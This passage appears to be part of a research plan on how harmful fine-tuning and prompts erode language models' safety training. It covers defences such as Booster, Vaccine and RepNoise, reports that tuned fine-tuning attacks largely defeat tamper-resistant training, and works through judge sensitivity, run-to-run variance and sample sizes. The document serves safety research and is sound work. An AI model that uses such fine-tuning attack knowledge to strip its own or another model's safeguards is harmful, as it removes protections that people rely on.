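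Prompt-only coverage could also explain the remaining 0.67. It makes no prediction about savings or probes, so neither result counts against it. More behavioural tests of the same three models wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both can predict the same gaps.

### Safety training that practises on altered weights

A fourth starting model could help separate these two explanations. Its safety training would include small changes to its weights, so that it practises on the kind of change that prompt-only coverage says is missing. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe one such method, called Booster. At each step, it computes the gradient $g_h$ of the loss on harmful answers and simulates a small step of harmful training,

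$$\tilde\theta=\theta-\epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}.$$

It then computes the harmful gradient again at the altered weights, giving $\tilde g_h$, restores the original weights, and updates them with

$$g=g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde g_h),$$

where $g_s$ is the ordinary safety gradient. The added term favours weights from which a harmful step makes little progress. A related method, Vaccine, alters activations instead. It shifts the output of each attention layer by a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the safety loss, and trains the model to stay safe anyway.

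Booster tests prompt-only coverage more directly than Vaccine does. If that explanation is right, practice on altered weights should reduce the effect of harmful training but barely change the effect of a prompt. Vaccine could protect against both, since prompts and training both change activations. Masking gives no particular reason to expect Booster to shrink the gap between training and prompts, but it could still explain a smaller gap if the practice had strengthened a thin control. A smaller gap would therefore support prompt-only coverage without refuting masking.

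An unchanged gap would count against prompt-only coverage only if the model had learned to withstand the simulated changes it was trained on. The experimenter can check this by applying new simulated steps of the same size. The experimenter also needs to measure how far real harmful training moves the weights, because a model that withstands a step of length 0.1 may fail after a much longer one. A control model should get the same data and the same number of updates, but with simulated steps in random directions.

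The choice of method also matters for the probes. *Antibody* (2026) describes RepNoise as training a model's representations of harmful text to resemble random noise. RepNoise would be a poor choice here because it is designed to remove the information that the probes are meant to detect.

Existing results don't settle whether this practice works. Akram and colleagues tested their models on only ten requests. After training on 500 harmful examples, the Booster model still refused five, the Vaccine model three, and a model trained with both methods two in one run and four in another. They had no model with ordinary safety training for comparison. In broader tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *TamperBench*) found that safety training designed to resist later changes largely failed once they tuned each attack's settings.

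### How much safety scores vary

Random variation between training runs can be as large as the effects that this experiment looks for. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, using five random seeds for each combination. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes over the same data with the same settings, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of 0.52 in log-odds. Scores also varied when they tested the same model five times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

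They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same harmless questions, which damaged its safety much less than training on answers written by people. Training on unfamiliar text can evidently reduce a model's safety even if the content is harmless. The bad answers and their harmless controls should therefore come from the same writer, or part of the measured effect could come from unfamiliar text.

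Evaluators also introduce errors. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary low-rank adapters with SafeLoRA, which projects an adapter's changes onto the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its harmful response rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% with the ordinary adapter and fell to 4.5% with the safest version of SafeLoRA.

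Much of SafeLoRA's large apparent gain in safety could be a gain in coherence, because models trained on this task often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automated judge, Llama Guard, marked many of those replies as unsafe. The choice of test questions also mattered. A Llama model trained on school mathematics was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

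A judge can even create an interaction where none exists. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model score the same answers with 12 differently worded instructions, all using the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The gap between the two models was 1.53 in log-odds with the wording that gave both their lowest rates, and 2.39 with one of the strictest wordings. Changing the judge's instructions between conditions could therefore produce an interaction of 0.86 in log-odds from identical answers.

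### What to fix beforehand

The experimenter should name one main interaction in advance, because with three doses, two outcome measures and several starting models, one of the many possible interactions could easily look significant by chance. A reasonable choice is the gap in the ordinary model minus the gap in the model without safety training, measured in log-odds at 128 examples.

The choice of scale matters because the models start with different scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at first lost more alignment after training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. This could be a real effect of their initial alignment, but a model that starts near the top of a 10-point scale also has more points to lose.

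The plan should match doses by the number of distinct examples and fix the number of passes over them. It can add a comparison matched by fit, using performance on the narrow task to decide when to stop training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly recommend choosing settings by performance on a task with checkable answers. The plan must also include the judge's exact instructions, both score thresholds, the rule for incoherent answers and the list of seeds. Without that list, an experimenter could drop an inconvenient run by calling it a failure.

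Two checks from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) would also help. A comparison of two sets of answers from the same model should show no difference, and a comparison where a known effect exists should detect it. Several explanations predict an interaction of zero, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand how small an interaction must be to count as zero.

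### How many answers and training runs

For $n$ answers in each of the four conditions that make up the main interaction, and $R$ training runs per starting model, the squared standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{n\,p_i(1-p_i)}+\frac{2\tau^2}{R}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the rate of misaligned answers in condition $i$ and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds between training runs. The formula assumes that answers are independent and that differences between copies of a starting model affect both routes equally. The true interaction has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detecting it, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains.

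The results of Fraser and colleagues suggest a $\tau$ of about 0.2, because their range is 0.52 and the largest and smallest of five random values are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart. With the invented rates for the ordinary model and the model without safety training, these are the numbers of answers needed to detect an interaction of 0.5.

| Training runs per starting model | Answers per condition |
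|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | About 7,100 |
| 5 | About 2,300 |
| 10 | About 1,500 |
| No variation between runs | About 1,200 |

With one run per starting model, the experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of about 0.8 or more, even with unlimited answers. Five runs per starting model are a sensible minimum. With five, about 125 answers per condition would be enough to detect an interaction as large as the invented 1.56, but planning for such a large effect would be unwise.

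That article's title refers to an interaction half the size of the main effect, which needs 16 times as much data as the main effect. An interaction the same size as the main effect needs four times as much. In the worked example, the interaction (1.56) is slightly larger than the average gap (1.32), so it would need about three times as much data.

Repeated answers to a few questions give less information than answers to many different ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example with a 198-question test. Taking 10 answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. The experimenter could therefore use 240 questions and take two answers per question from each of five runs, for 2,400 answers per condition. Using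 the same questions throughout also allows question-by-question comparisons, which remove some of the noise.

If the harmless controls had misalignment rates of 2%, subtracting them in log-odds would make the sum in the formula grow more than sixfold, because log-odds estimates are very uncertain when rates are near zero. It is better to leave the controls out of the main interaction and check separately that their rates stay low.

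At 2,400 answers each, the 36 conditions and three untouched models require about 94,000 answers before any recovery tests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* scored more than a million, so this is feasible. Training takes more compute, since running everything five times requires 15 starting models and 90 fine-tuned ones. An experimenter with less compute could begin with the four conditions in the main interaction, which require only 10 starting models and 10 harmful training runs.
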